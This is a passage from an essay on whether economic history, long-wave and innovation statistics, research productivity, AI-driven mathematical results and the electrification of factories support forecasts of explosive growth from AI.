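By the model's estimates, growth was surprisingly fast during the Industrial Revolution and has been surprisingly slow since about 1970. If random shocks and δ are both zero, the time left until output becomes infinite is 1/(B × the current growth rate). With B at ½, the growth of about 3 percent a year seen in the 2010s would put the singularity 67 years away. An explosion within 28 years, as in the median forecast, would require initial growth of about 7 percent a year. The forecast of 2047 therefore depends on treating half a century of slower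 growth as bad luck from which the economy is about to recover.

Roodman took the result as evidence that the world economy is unstable over the long run and could collapse as well as take off, especially if growth destroys the natural resources it needs. He did not expect output to become infinite either.

### From population to AI

The fall in birth rates explains why hyperbolic growth ended, and it is also the basis of an argument that AI could restart it. In a popular version of this argument, *1960*, Alexander (2019) claims that the feedback loop between population and ideas broke when richer societies stopped having more children, and that this "cancelled" the singularity. AI could restore the loop by turning money directly into researchers.

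Tom Davidson's report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, argues that growth of 30 percent a year should be taken seriously. Long-run growth rates have risen greatly. Models with feedback between ideas and population explain both the rise and why it stopped when population no longer responded to income. If AI systems could do the work of people, including research, higher output would again lead to more workers and more ideas, and the same models would predict explosive growth.

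This argument is stronger than an extrapolation from the curve, because it doesn't depend on the date the curve predicts. Davidson gave little weight to the dates from models such as Roodman's, because he recognised that these models predict faster growth than the world has had recently. The history serves instead as evidence for a mechanism. Li and colleagues remark that hyperbolic growth has come back "as a hypothesis about software". The explosion then depends on whether AI can replace human researchers and workers almost completely, which no historical series can test.

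### How much weight the early data can bear

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) questioned whether history supports even the mechanism. Most estimates of ancient population are little better than guesses. There was no world census in 5000 BC, so scholars multiply an assumed population density by the inhabited area. Hanson's figures for early output come from the economist Brad DeLong, who inferred early incomes largely from population growth, so they add little evidence independent of the population estimates.

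Growth rates are even less reliable than the totals. Suppose two population estimates a thousand years apart could each be 50 percent too high or a third too low. If one is too high and the other too low by those amounts, the calculated growth rate is wrong by 0.08 percentage points a year, which is as large as the growth rate itself in most of the rows for the ancient and medieval world.

Garfinkel also argued that a simpler history fits these data about as well. Growth may have been slow and roughly constant for thousands of years after the spread of farming, until the Industrial Revolution raised it within a few centuries. A hyperbola would still seem to fit the whole period well, because any curve that stays low for a long time and then rises steeply resembles one. If industrialisation was a single transition with its own causes, such as new institutions, cheap coal or modern science,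 it provides little evidence about whether growth tends to accelerate.

Defenders of the hyperbola can answer that shocks hid the trend. The centuries of weak growth after AD 1 include the Plague of Justinian and the collapse of several empires, and the Black Death came later. A model with lasting random shocks, such as Roodman's, allows for long periods of little or no growth. Defenders can also point out that some of the acceleration is too large to be a measurement error. Forager populations cannot have grown by even 0.05 percent a year for a million years, because four thousand people growing at that rate would exceed the present population in about 29,000 years. The feedback model also offers a reason for growth to have sped up, which calling the Industrial Revolution a single transition does not.

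These replies show that the hyperbola is compatible with the record, but not that the record favours it over one or two jumps. The flat stretch from 1000 BC to AD 1500 is hard to explain if population size was the main influence on growth. The isolated regions are probably better evidence for Kremer's mechanism than the time series is.

Both readings allow growth to accelerate again, so the choice between them matters less for AI forecasts than it might seem. If past growth followed a smooth hyperbola, another acceleration would be normal once the feedback returns. If it came in one or two jumps, growth rates can rise far above anything on record, but such jumps are rare and happened for reasons that people at the time did not foresee. Garfinkel's argument removes a reason to expect explosive growth by a particular decade, but gives no reason to think it impossible.

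### Signs of a singularity in modern data

Modern statistics avoid the guesswork in long-run records. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs, mainly in American data, that cheap computing was about to cause explosive economic growth. The answer depends on how readily computing can replace other inputs, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If it can replace them readily, then as its price falls, firms and consumers should spend a growing share of their money on it, capital should take a growing share of income, and productivity and wages should rise faster and faster. If computing is a poor substitute, its share of spending should shrink as it gets cheaper, as farming's did.

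Two of Nordhaus's seven tests were positive. Capital's share of income had risen, and so had the share of computers, software and similar equipment in the capital stock. Extrapolating these trends still put a singularity roughly a century away. The other five tests were negative; for instance, productivity growth had slowed rather than sped up, and consumers had not moved their spending towards the goods whose prices were falling fastest. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

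The results are good evidence that firms' use of computing before the recent AI boom was not causing an economic explosion. They are weaker evidence about AI that can replace workers, because such AI would change the elasticity that the tests estimate. For example, a company may not need an accountant if AI can do the accounting, though it still needs one to use a faster spreadsheet.

A fast-growing sector also takes time to show up in total output. Suppose one sector makes up 1 percent of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2 percent. At constant prices, total growth is 3 percent in the first year and still below 6 percent in the third, but it passes 14 percent in the fifth and 37 percent in the seventh. Falling prices would normally reduce the sector's weight and delay or prevent this acceleration. Still, the example shows that national accounts could look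 unremarkable a few years before growth becomes explosive.

### Lists of milestones

Some writers list turning points, such as the first cells, language, farming and the computer, instead of measuring output. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil plotted 15 such lists on one chart. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event took place and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, with the gaps between events shrinking from hundreds of millions of years to a few decades. Kurzweil presented this as evidence that evolution and technology form one accelerating process.

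As with Grinin and Korotayev's phases, the line could also appear because people remember more of the recent past. Kurzweil answered that the lists came from many sources, including encyclopaedias, museums and individual scientists. But more compilers help only if their biases differ, and all of them looked back from about the same date. A better test would use lists from 1750 or 1900. If those also imply a singularity in the twenty-first century, the acceleration is probably real. If each implies a date near its own publication, the apparent acceleration comes from how people remember history.

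The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis collected most of these lists before Kurzweil used them, but drew the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil's. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis combined them into 28 milestones. He assumed that a milestone's importance equals the change it brings multiplied by the length of the quiet period that follows. If all the milestones are equally important, one followed by a quiet period half as long brings twice as much change. He then fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the resulting series.

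Both curves fit the past well, but their forecasts soon diverged. The exponential put the next milestone before 2010, with others following within years. The S-curve, which Modis preferred, placed the world near the curve's inflection point, where change is fastest, and put the next milestone in the 2030s, with lengthening gaps after that.

The disagreement depends on the last few milestones. The final four are the Industrial Revolution, roughly 225 years before 2000; modern physics, cars and radio, roughly 100 years before; nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA, roughly 50 years before; and the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, roughly 5 years before. The gaps between them are 125, 50 and 45 years. The last gap is barely shorter than the one before, which favours levelling off. If Modis had dated the final milestone to the personal computer, around 1980,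 the last gap would have been 30 years and the acceleration would have seemed to continue. Because one debatable date can change the result, the lists are of little use for deciding between continued acceleration and levelling off.

### Searching for long waves

In 1940, Kuznets set the standard for evidence of long waves. According to Goldstein, in *The Long Wave Debate 1*, Kuznets required evidence that fluctuations of about the right length recur at roughly the same time in various important parts of economic life, and an account of what causes them. He thought Kondratiev's evidence did not meet the first requirement. The waves appeared in prices and other monetary series, and their peaks coincided with the Napoleonic Wars, the period around the American Civil War, and the First World War.

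Other critics developed this objection by pointing to war. Governments at war buy heavily while production struggles to keep up, so prices rise, then fall when peace returns. Norman Silberling, writing in 1943, found that American wars regularly brought inflation without a matching change in production, and concluded that the long wave existed only in prices. On this view, the regularity of the waves would reflect the timing of wars. Kondratiev answered a similar criticism by arguing that long upswings lead to war by intensifying competition for markets and raw materials. Price data alone can't establish the direction of causation.

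A better test is therefore to look for long waves in output too. In *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics*, Korotayev and Tsirel (2010) examined annual growth in world output from 1870 to 2007. Spectral analysis splits a series into regular cycles of different lengths and measures how much of the variation each accounts for. They found a cycle of 52 to 53 years, with a significance level of between 4 and 5 percent, which means that if growth had no such cycle, a signal at least this strong would appear by chance 4 to 5 percent of the time. They also found shorter cycles, including one of about 17 years, which they interpreted as a third of the long wave.

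Korotayev and Tsirel's evidence for a cycle narrowly passes the usual 5 percent significance test, but the result depends on several choices. To reduce the influence of the world wars, they replaced the growth rates of the war years with averages. This is reasonable, but other researchers might have left the figures alone or removed different years. If a researcher tries three independent versions of a test, there is a 14 percent chance that at least one passes at the 5 percent level by luck. The result also depends on how growth is assumed to behave without a cycle. When good and bad decades tend to persist, as in many economies, random movements produce slow swings much more often than if each year were independent.

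The main difficulty is that the record is short. The 138 years from 1870 to 2007 contain only 2.6 cycles of 52 or 53 years, and even two full centuries contain just four 50-year waves, with three intervals between peaks. A short record also makes the length of the cycle hard to estimate. Over 138 years, a wave that repeats exactly twice has a period of 69 years and one that repeats exactly three times has a period of 46, and spectral analysis can barely distinguish periods between these two. Data from 1870 to 2007 therefore couldn't show convincingly that waves last 50 years instead of 60, let alone that they recur reliably.

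Most of the evidence for long waves in output may come from one episode, the post-war boom. In Angus Maddison's figures, on which much of this work depends, world output grew by about 2.1 percent a year from 1870 to 1913, 1.8 percent from 1913 to 1950, 4.9 percent from 1950 to 1973 and 3 percent over the next quarter-century. A single large rise and fall in growth can look like a cycle of about the length that wave theories predict, but those theories also require earlier cycles.

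Earlier tests on individual countries mostly failed to find long waves in output. *A Spectral Analysis of the Kondratieff Cycle* (Van Ewijk, 1982) found long waves in prices but no convincing ones in output for Britain, France, Germany and the United States. *Phases of Economic Growth, 1850–1973* (Solomou, 1987) also rejected the 50-year wave in output and found better support for swings of about 20 years. Hecht's cycle of about 50 years conflicts with these results.

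The historian and statistician Rainer Metz has examined why studies of long waves reach different answers. *The Long-Wave Debate* (Vasko 1987) summarises three weaknesses he found in Kondratiev's original method: the choice of trend, the false cycles that averaging can create, and the difficulty of dating peaks and troughs. The choice of trend matters most for modern tests. A single exponential fitted to output since 1870 leaves a long dip between the world wars and a long hump after the second, which together look like a wave. If the trend growth rate can change in 1914 and 1945, much of the wave disappears. In *Do Kondratieff Waves Exist?* (2011), Metz applied newer techniques and found that the evidence still depends heavily on how the researcher models the trend and treats the shocks of the world wars.

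Researchers could look for more cycles in older records. Goldstein's study covers the past five centuries, long enough for about ten waves. But the early records are mainly prices, so Kuznets's objection applies again, and an economy of peasant farms may not have had the same cycles as an industrial one. Waiting for new data is slow because each wave takes half a century. A 1930s study by the economic historian Jürgen Kuczynski found no long waves in industrial prices. Vasko reports that by 1985 Kuczynski had accepted that long waves exist, but still had no satisfactory explanation for them and suspected that they might not continue.

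Even if such waves were proven to exist, they would be of limited use in forecasting transformative AI. In Maddison's figures, annual growth in the best and worst of these periods differs by about three percentage points. Knowing that the world was entering an upswing or a downswing might therefore change a forecast from 3 percent to 5 percent, or to 2 percent. It would help very little in estimating the chance of 30 percent growth, which would require a mechanism that did not operate in any past wave.

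## Counts of inventions, patents and research effort

New technology shows up in output figures late and indirectly, because an invention may take decades to spread and a war or an oil shock can hide its effect. Some researchers therefore count inventions or measure the effort that goes into them. Many of their disagreements stem from different decisions about what counts as one invention.

### Do major innovations come in clusters?

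Mensch's theory that depressions set off bursts of innovation relied on a list of basic innovations, with peaks around 1825, 1886 and 1935. The economist Alfred Kleinknecht later merged several such lists and also found clusters. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, describes faults in both. Mensch drew on a book that was mainly about invention, not first sales, and whose case studies were not chosen to be representative. Kleinknecht counted an innovation once for every list it appeared on, which gave some innovations extra weight for no clear reason. Kleinknecht and Solomos Solomou also compared periods whose boundaries came from the supposed dates of the long waves, but drawing boundaries around good and bad stretches can produce a difference between them even in random data.

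Random events bunch more than most people expect. If innovations arrive independently at a steady average rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. With an average of two a year, about one year in seven has none and about one in seven has four or more. A test for clustering therefore has to check whether the counts vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts.

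Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, built such a test. De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, describe the data. The series merges two earlier lists, counting each innovation once and using the earlier date where the lists disagree. It runs from 1764 to 1976 and never exceeds eight innovations in a year.

The regression separates three sources of variation. The first is the trend, which matters because a rising average can look like clustering. Suppose innovations arrive at random, once a year on average in one century and three times a year in the next. Over the two centuries combined, the yearly count has a mean of 2 and a variance of 3, although neither century has clusters. Silverberg and Verspagen therefore let the expected number of innovations per year follow a smooth curve over time.

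They then compared the Poisson model with a negative binomial one, in which each year's rate also varies at random around the trend:

variance = μ + αμ²

Here μ is the expected number of innovations and α measures the extra variation. If α is zero, the model is Poisson. The negative binomial model fit the data clearly better, so major innovations bunch more than independent events would.

For clusters of innovations to form a cycle, years with many innovations would have to follow one another and recur at regular intervals, so that the date of the last cluster helped predict the next. Silverberg reports that tests found neither persistence nor regular intervals. The clusters appear random, more like the irregular bursts in Arthur and Polak's circuits than a 50-year wave.

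De Groot and Franses reached a different conclusion from the same data. They added sine waves to the Poisson model, tried 66 cycle lengths, and kept the five that fitted best: 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. With so many lengths tried, some are likely to fit well by luck, and the 13-year and 34-year cycles were not statistically significant. The evidence for the 61-year cycle is stronger, because its p-value of 0.0001 would remain below 1 percent even after multiplying by 66 to allow for the search. But that p-value is probably too small, because it comes from a Poisson model, and Silverberg and Verspagen had found that these counts vary more than such a model allows. The series also covers only three and a half 61-year cycles.

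Even if the cycle is real, it gives Mensch's theory only partial support. De Groot and Franses compared the combined effect of their five cycles with the usual dates for Kondratiev waves. From the 1880s onwards, innovation peaked near the economy's low points, as Mensch would expect, but between 1750 and 1850 innovation and the economy were at their lowest at the same time.

Innovations that arrive at random could still cause long swings in output. Silverberg reports simulations, made with Doris Lehnert, in which innovations arrive at a constant average rate and spread through investment in new equipment. Simulated output fluctuates over periods of roughly 40 to 60 years, but without a regular rhythm. Silverberg and Lehnert also found that bursts of innovation predicted faster productivity growth 20 to 30 years later, but had almost no correlation with productivity growth at the time.

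### Breakthroughs in the text of patents

Lists of major innovations depend on historians' opinions. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) instead identifies breakthroughs from the wording of more than nine million US patents granted between 1840 and 2010. Breakthroughs are patents whose wording differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones.

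Their method gives most weight to words that a patent uses often but that earlier patents rarely used. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor was among the first to contain the phrase "alternating current". A standard measure would treat the phrase as unimportant because thousands of later patents use it. Kelly and colleagues count only its use up to 1888, so it gets a high weight when they compare Tesla's patent with later ones. They score the similarity of each pair of patents from 0 to 1, then calculate:

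importance = total similarity to patents of the next 10 years / total similarity to patents of the previous 5 years

A 1990 patent on an alternating-current ignition system resembles many later patents but also many earlier ones, so its ratio of later to earlier similarity is unremarkable. Kelly and colleagues adjusted these ratios for each year's average, classed the top tenth of all patents as breakthroughs, and divided the number of breakthroughs by the US population.

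They found three waves. The first, from 1870 to 1880, included the telephone, electric lighting and better railways. The second, from 1920 to 1935, came mainly from chemicals and plastics. The third began in 1985 with computing, genetics and telecommunications, and was still under way when the data ended.

As a check, they compiled about 250 famous patents from published lists. On average, these scored higher than 74 percent of all patents, compared with 54 percent when ranked by the number of later patents citing them. But the method placed pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth. It also favours inventions that other inventors took up within ten years.

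These waves are better evidence for uneven progress than the older lists are, because nobody chose the breakthroughs by hand. But they are weak evidence for a cycle, because three waves give only two intervals between starting dates, of 50 and 65 years. Their timing also doesn't fit Mensch's theory well, since the second wave began almost a decade before the Great Depression and the third ran through mostly prosperous years.

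The third wave may also partly reflect a change in patenting. Patents per head were roughly flat from 1870 to 1930, so the first wave and most of the second must come from a larger share of patents qualifying as breakthroughs. After 1980, patents per head rose sharply. Kelly and colleagues warn that when firms in a field start patenting more, as software firms did, the early patents can look influential because many similar ones follow. Because the method needs ten years of later patents, it provides little evidence yet about recent AI.

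### New components and new combinations

Patents can also be used to test the idea that inventors mostly recombine what already exists. *Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) uses the codes that US patent examiners assigned to inventions between 1790 and 2010. The roughly 161,000 codes each describe a fairly narrow capability, such as using high-temperature superconductors in a measuring device. The paper treats each code as a component and each patent's set of codes as a combination.

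Suppose the first patent has code A, the second and third each have A and B, and the fourth has C, D and E. The four patents contain five distinct codes and three distinct combinations, because the third patent repeats the second's combination.

Until about 1870, patents, components and combinations all grew exponentially at similar rates. After that, new components became rare while patents and combinations kept growing together. Throughout the two centuries, about 60 percent of patents introduced a new combination and 40 percent reused an old one. Patents with a single code fell from nearly half of all patents in the nineteenth century to about 12 percent.

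This supports the combinatorial account's central claim. Inventors kept producing new combinations for well over a century after the supply of new components had slowed, and they were not close to running out. The 161,000 codes can form about 13 billion pairs, more than a thousand times the number of patents in the data.

The results don't support the explosive versions of the theory. If every possible combination had the same chance of becoming an invention, new combinations should have grown far faster than patents. They grew in proportion to patents instead, which fits Weitzman's model, where the limit is the work of developing combinations. But patents are a product of that work, so the data can't show whether inventors who searched much faster would have found many more useful combinations.

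The slowdown in new components is less certain, because it depends on how examiners define them. By Youn and colleagues' count, about 150,000 of the codes had appeared by the late nineteenth century, before the aeroplane, antibiotics or the transistor. Many codes must therefore describe general functions that later technologies performed in new ways. Examiners also reclassify old patents whenever they create a code, so a capability they first recognised in 1980 may be dated to 1860. This makes early growth in components look faster and later growth look slower.

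The constant 60 percent may also hide a change. Patents have come to carry more codes on average, and a longer list is more likely to be unique, so the share of new combinations should have risen if inventors had stayed equally adventurous. Youn and colleagues also found that the share of combinations within one broad class of technology fell from about half before 1930 to about 30 percent after the Second World War, then returned to about half. Inventors may have become less adventurous recently, though the codes don't measure how useful an invention is.

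### Innovation per head

The physicist Jonathan Huebner argued in 2005 that innovation had been slowing since the nineteenth century. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, he took about 7,200 events from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate peaked in 1873. By the early 2000s it had fallen to about seven innovations a year per billion people, roughly the same as in 1600. Huebner told *New Scientist* that the rate would reach the level of the Dark Ages by 2024.

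This result depends heavily on dividing by population. The world had about twelve times as many people in 2005 as in 1600, so the same rate per head means about twelve times as many innovations a year. In Kremer's model, the total matters rather than the rate per head. Huebner's figures conflict with Kremer's assumption that ideas get no harder to find, but they don't show that technology as a whole was advancing more slowly in 2005 than in 1873.

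Kurzweil replied that the list was arbitrary and had no basis as a measure of innovation. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the lists of milestones he used to show acceleration. Historians have to choose a few hundred events from each period, and they can't yet know which recent inventions will prove important. The futurist John Smart raised a different objection, that more and more innovation takes place inside computers and other machines, where few people notice it. For example, a history of technology is unlikely to mention a change that doubles a data centre's efficiency.

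Huebner also found that US patents per head had peaked around 1915. The surge in patents after 1980 weakens that evidence, but doesn't prove that innovation recovered, because firms can file more patents without inventing more. Simple counts like these can't establish either a decline or an acceleration, because they depend too much on what people choose to record.

### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

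One way around this problem is to ask what later researchers do with a piece of work. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with a measure called the CD index:

CD = (works citing only the paper − works citing both the paper and its sources) / all works citing the paper or its sources

A disruptive paper makes its sources obsolete, so later researchers cite it without them. If, in the five years after a paper appears, six works cite it but not its sources, two cite both and two cite only the sources, its index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. The index ranges from −1 to 1.

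The average disruption index fell by more than 90 percent for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by about 80 to 90 percent for patents between 1980 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant. The average fell because researchers produced many more works that were not highly disruptive, as one would expect if additional effort brings diminishing returns.

Holst and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that most of the decline came from missing data. If a database has no record of a paper's sources, the index can't count later works that cite them. In the example above, all eight works that cite the paper would seem to cite it without its sources, and its index would rise from 0.4 to 1. Older papers are more likely to have missing references, so this raises the average index for earlier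 decades.

A few such papers can create a steep decline. Suppose the true average stays at 0.02, but the share of papers with missing references falls from 20 percent to 2 percent. The measured average then falls from about 0.22 to 0.04, a decline of more than 80 percent.

Park and colleagues replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the decline remains when they exclude works without references or adjust for them statistically. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli point out in *The Disruption Index Is Biased by Citation Inflation* that growing reference lists bias the index even for works with complete records. An author who cites 50 works is more likely than one who cites 10 to cite both a paper and one of its sources, however original the paper is.

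Some of Park and colleagues' evidence doesn't depend on citations. The vocabulary of papers and patents became less varied, and verbs associated with making things gave way to verbs associated with improving them. That makes some decline plausible, but the dispute leaves its size very uncertain. It is also unclear what a 90 percent fall in an average close to zero means for the speed of technological change, so using it in a growth model would be a mistake.

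### More researchers for the same progress

Economists measure slowing invention more directly through research productivity, the rate of technological improvement divided by the research effort that went into it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measures it for several fields. The paper's best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

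They estimated effort by dividing the total research spending of chip makers and their suppliers by the wages of skilled workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. Doubling every two years is equivalent to growth of 35 percent a year with continuous compounding.

| | 1971 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort (1971 = 1) | 1 | 18 |
| Growth in transistors per chip | 35% a year | 35% a year |
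| Growth per unit of effort | 35% | 1.9% |

Research productivity in chip making fell by about 6.8 percent a year, halving roughly every ten years. Progress stayed steady only because the industry kept adding researchers. Moore's law was partly a target, since chip makers and their suppliers coordinated their plans around it and spent what they needed to meet it. A smooth performance curve can therefore hide how quickly the work is getting harder.

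The growth models' equations imply that if the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, and each doubling had made the next one harder by the same amount as in reality, the number of transistors on a chip would have risen about 1,100-fold by 2014 instead of about three-million-fold. By then, each doubling would have taken nearly eight years.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity also fell for crop yields, medical research and most of the firms they studied. In the US economy as a whole, research effort rose by a factor of 23 from the 1930s to the 2000s, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

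The economy-wide figure is the easiest to question because it measures new ideas by total factor productivity, which can slow for other reasons, such as weak competition or the growth of services that are hard to automate. *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort and colleagues, 2025) followed American firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher rose. The link between patents and a firm's growth was fairly stable, and the slowdown came from parts of growth unrelated to patenting. Patents are an imperfect measure too, but these results suggest that the 41-fold fall exaggerates how much harder ideas have become to find. The chip estimate avoids the problem with productivity because it uses a physical measure of progress.

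### Why an explosion could still happen

The rate of progress is research effort multiplied by research productivity, so progress can speed up even as productivity falls. If productivity falls by a third while effort doubles, progress speeds up by a third. Falling research productivity therefore does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion, though sceptics often cite it to argue that it does.

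An AI workforce could grow much faster than a human one, but it would also use up the easy ideas sooner, so its growth shouldn't be compared with the fall in research productivity per year. The fall per doubling of technology is more useful because it measures how much extra effort each new doubling requires.

The difference is large for chips. Between 1971 and 2014, transistors per chip doubled about 21.5 times while research effort doubled about 4.2 times. That makes r, the returns to research effort, about 5, well above the threshold of 1. Each doubling of transistors per chip raised the effort needed for the next one by only 14 percent. If research effort had doubled every time transistors per chip did, each doubling would have taken about 57 percent as long as the one before.

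The same calculation for the whole economy gives the opposite answer.

| | Transistors per chip | US total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in research productivity | 18-fold | 41-fold |
| Increase in effort needed to keep the same pace after one doubling | 1.14 times | about 8.6 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) | about 5 | about 0.3 |

Research productivity fell substantially in both cases, and faster for chips than for the economy. Chips are nevertheless far above the threshold, while the economy is far below it, because chips improved so much more. Sceptics can correctly cite Moore's law as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, but the same example favours an explosion.

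An r of 5 probably overstates the strength of the loop. It attributes all progress in chips to chip research, though chip makers also benefited from advances in optics, chemistry and software that other industries paid for. Doubling the transistors on a chip does not necessarily double the research it can do, and each generation of chips needs new factories. The economy's low r is not conclusive either, because it applies to one measure of technology in general. A loop could start in a field with much higher returns, and progress in one field can speed up progress in others.

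Both estimates also come entirely from human researchers, whereas AI researchers could themselves improve with each round.

### Open problems in mathematics

There is now a count of mathematical discoveries made largely by AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

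An older estimate of the normal pace is similar. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* followed conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found that about half were resolved within 100 years of being proposed. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about one in 300 open problems in six months. The recent rate for the top 100 is about 90 times as high. The two lists differ, and AI Impacts warns that its own is probably biased, but errors in the lists could hardly explain such a large gap.

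Mathematicians had worked on many of these problems for decades, so this is strong evidence against the view that a field must keep slowing down once its easy problems are gone. It doesn't yet show that the new pace will last, because AI systems may be solving a backlog of problems within reach of the new methods and leaving the harder ones.

It is also doubtful that other fields will see anything similar, because mathematical results are so easy to check. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 problems out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42 percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They put the average cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. The model failed on about nine problems in ten, but those failures used only computing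 time. Similarly, about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches the market, but each failure can take years and cost many millions of dollars.

Automatic checking also helps developers train better models, because a computer can grade millions of attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes unsolved problems chosen so that a program can test any proposed solution, but few questions in medicine or economics can be tested this way.

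Counterexamples are often the easiest results to check, but they make up a minority of AI results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues put the share in OpenAI's release at 21 percent. AI systems are evidently good at constructing long arguments as well as at finding counterexamples.

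Resolving a problem is still several steps from changing a technology. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical uses for any of OpenAI's results, but expected some of the ideas to become useful once people understood them.

AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and medicine in how long it takes to test an idea. A computer can check in seconds whether a piece of code runs faster, but testing a new training method may take weeks on thousands of chips.

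## Histories of steam, electricity and computing

In the best-studied cases, major inventions took decades to raise economic output noticeably. Economic historians usually attribute the delay to the changes firms had to make to use the new technology well. Forecasters who expect AI to change the economy slowly rely on these cases, especially the electrification of American factories.

### Rebuilding the factory around the motor

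In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David answered in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about the dynamo, or electric generator. Thomas Edison had opened the first central generating stations in 1881, and manufacturers had probably used electric motors since 1883. Yet productivity in American manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s.

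*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories moved from steam to electric power. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned steel shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor, and belts carried the power down to rows of machines. Every shaft turned all day, however few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole building. Turning the shafts alone used a third to three-quarters of the engine's power.

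The first large electric motors replaced only the steam engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. In the 1890s some manufacturers began giving each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. They could then shut down one department while the others kept running, and they typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so saving a quarter of it lowered total costs by less than 1 percent.

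Much larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of lining them up under a shaft. With the ceiling clear, they could install cranes and skylights and build lighter roofs. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

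Even so, unit drive did not become the most common arrangement until after the First World War. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, toolmakers had to redesign their machines to take a motor, and few owners wanted to scrap equipment that still worked. Cheap power from electric utilities also arrived late. In 1909, factories still generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity.

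The table shows the spread of motors alongside Devine's productivity figures. The motor share for 1889 comes from *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David 2000).

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
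| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Manufacturing output per hour grew by 1.1 percent a year between 1909 and 1919, and by 5.6 percent a year over the next decade. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, rose by half. David found that the surge was closely associated with the spread of motors on individual machines. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites estimates that attribute a quarter to a half of manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to electricity.

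Part of the delay is arithmetic. David points out that a cost-saving technology raises productivity growth most only after half of production has adopted it. Suppose a new method halves costs and spreads along an S-curve. Adoption is fastest at the halfway point, but each further step cuts average costs by a larger percentage because they have already fallen. Productivity growth therefore peaks later, when 59 percent of production uses the new method.

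### Was the delay about learning or about power lines?

Newer research suggests that factories could reorganise quickly once they had cheap power. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) compared industries that used a lot of power with industries that used little, both near early hydroelectric plants and far from them. Within 70 kilometres of a plant, productivity was already growing faster by 1900 in the industries that used a lot of power. Those industries also changed their equipment and their mix of workers within about ten years. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without considering location, they found the familiar long lag. Places with cheap electricity therefore benefited quickly, even though the country as a whole took much longer.

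Damron's records of North Carolina cotton mills are consistent with this account. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. Mills were more likely to switch if they were within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant or owned by a corporation, which could probably raise money more easily than a partnership.

This weakens the usual lesson for AI, which most firms can use with equipment they already have. The American surge may also be a poor guide to electricity in general. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general productivity boost from electric power.

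### Steam's small and late contribution

Steam took even longer. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) used growth accounting to estimate steam's effect on British output per worker. This method adds the extra output from investment in a technology to the savings from making the technology cheaper or better. The table compares the results, which include railways, with the same calculation for American computing and telecommunications.

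| Technology | Period | Contribution to annual growth in output per worker (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
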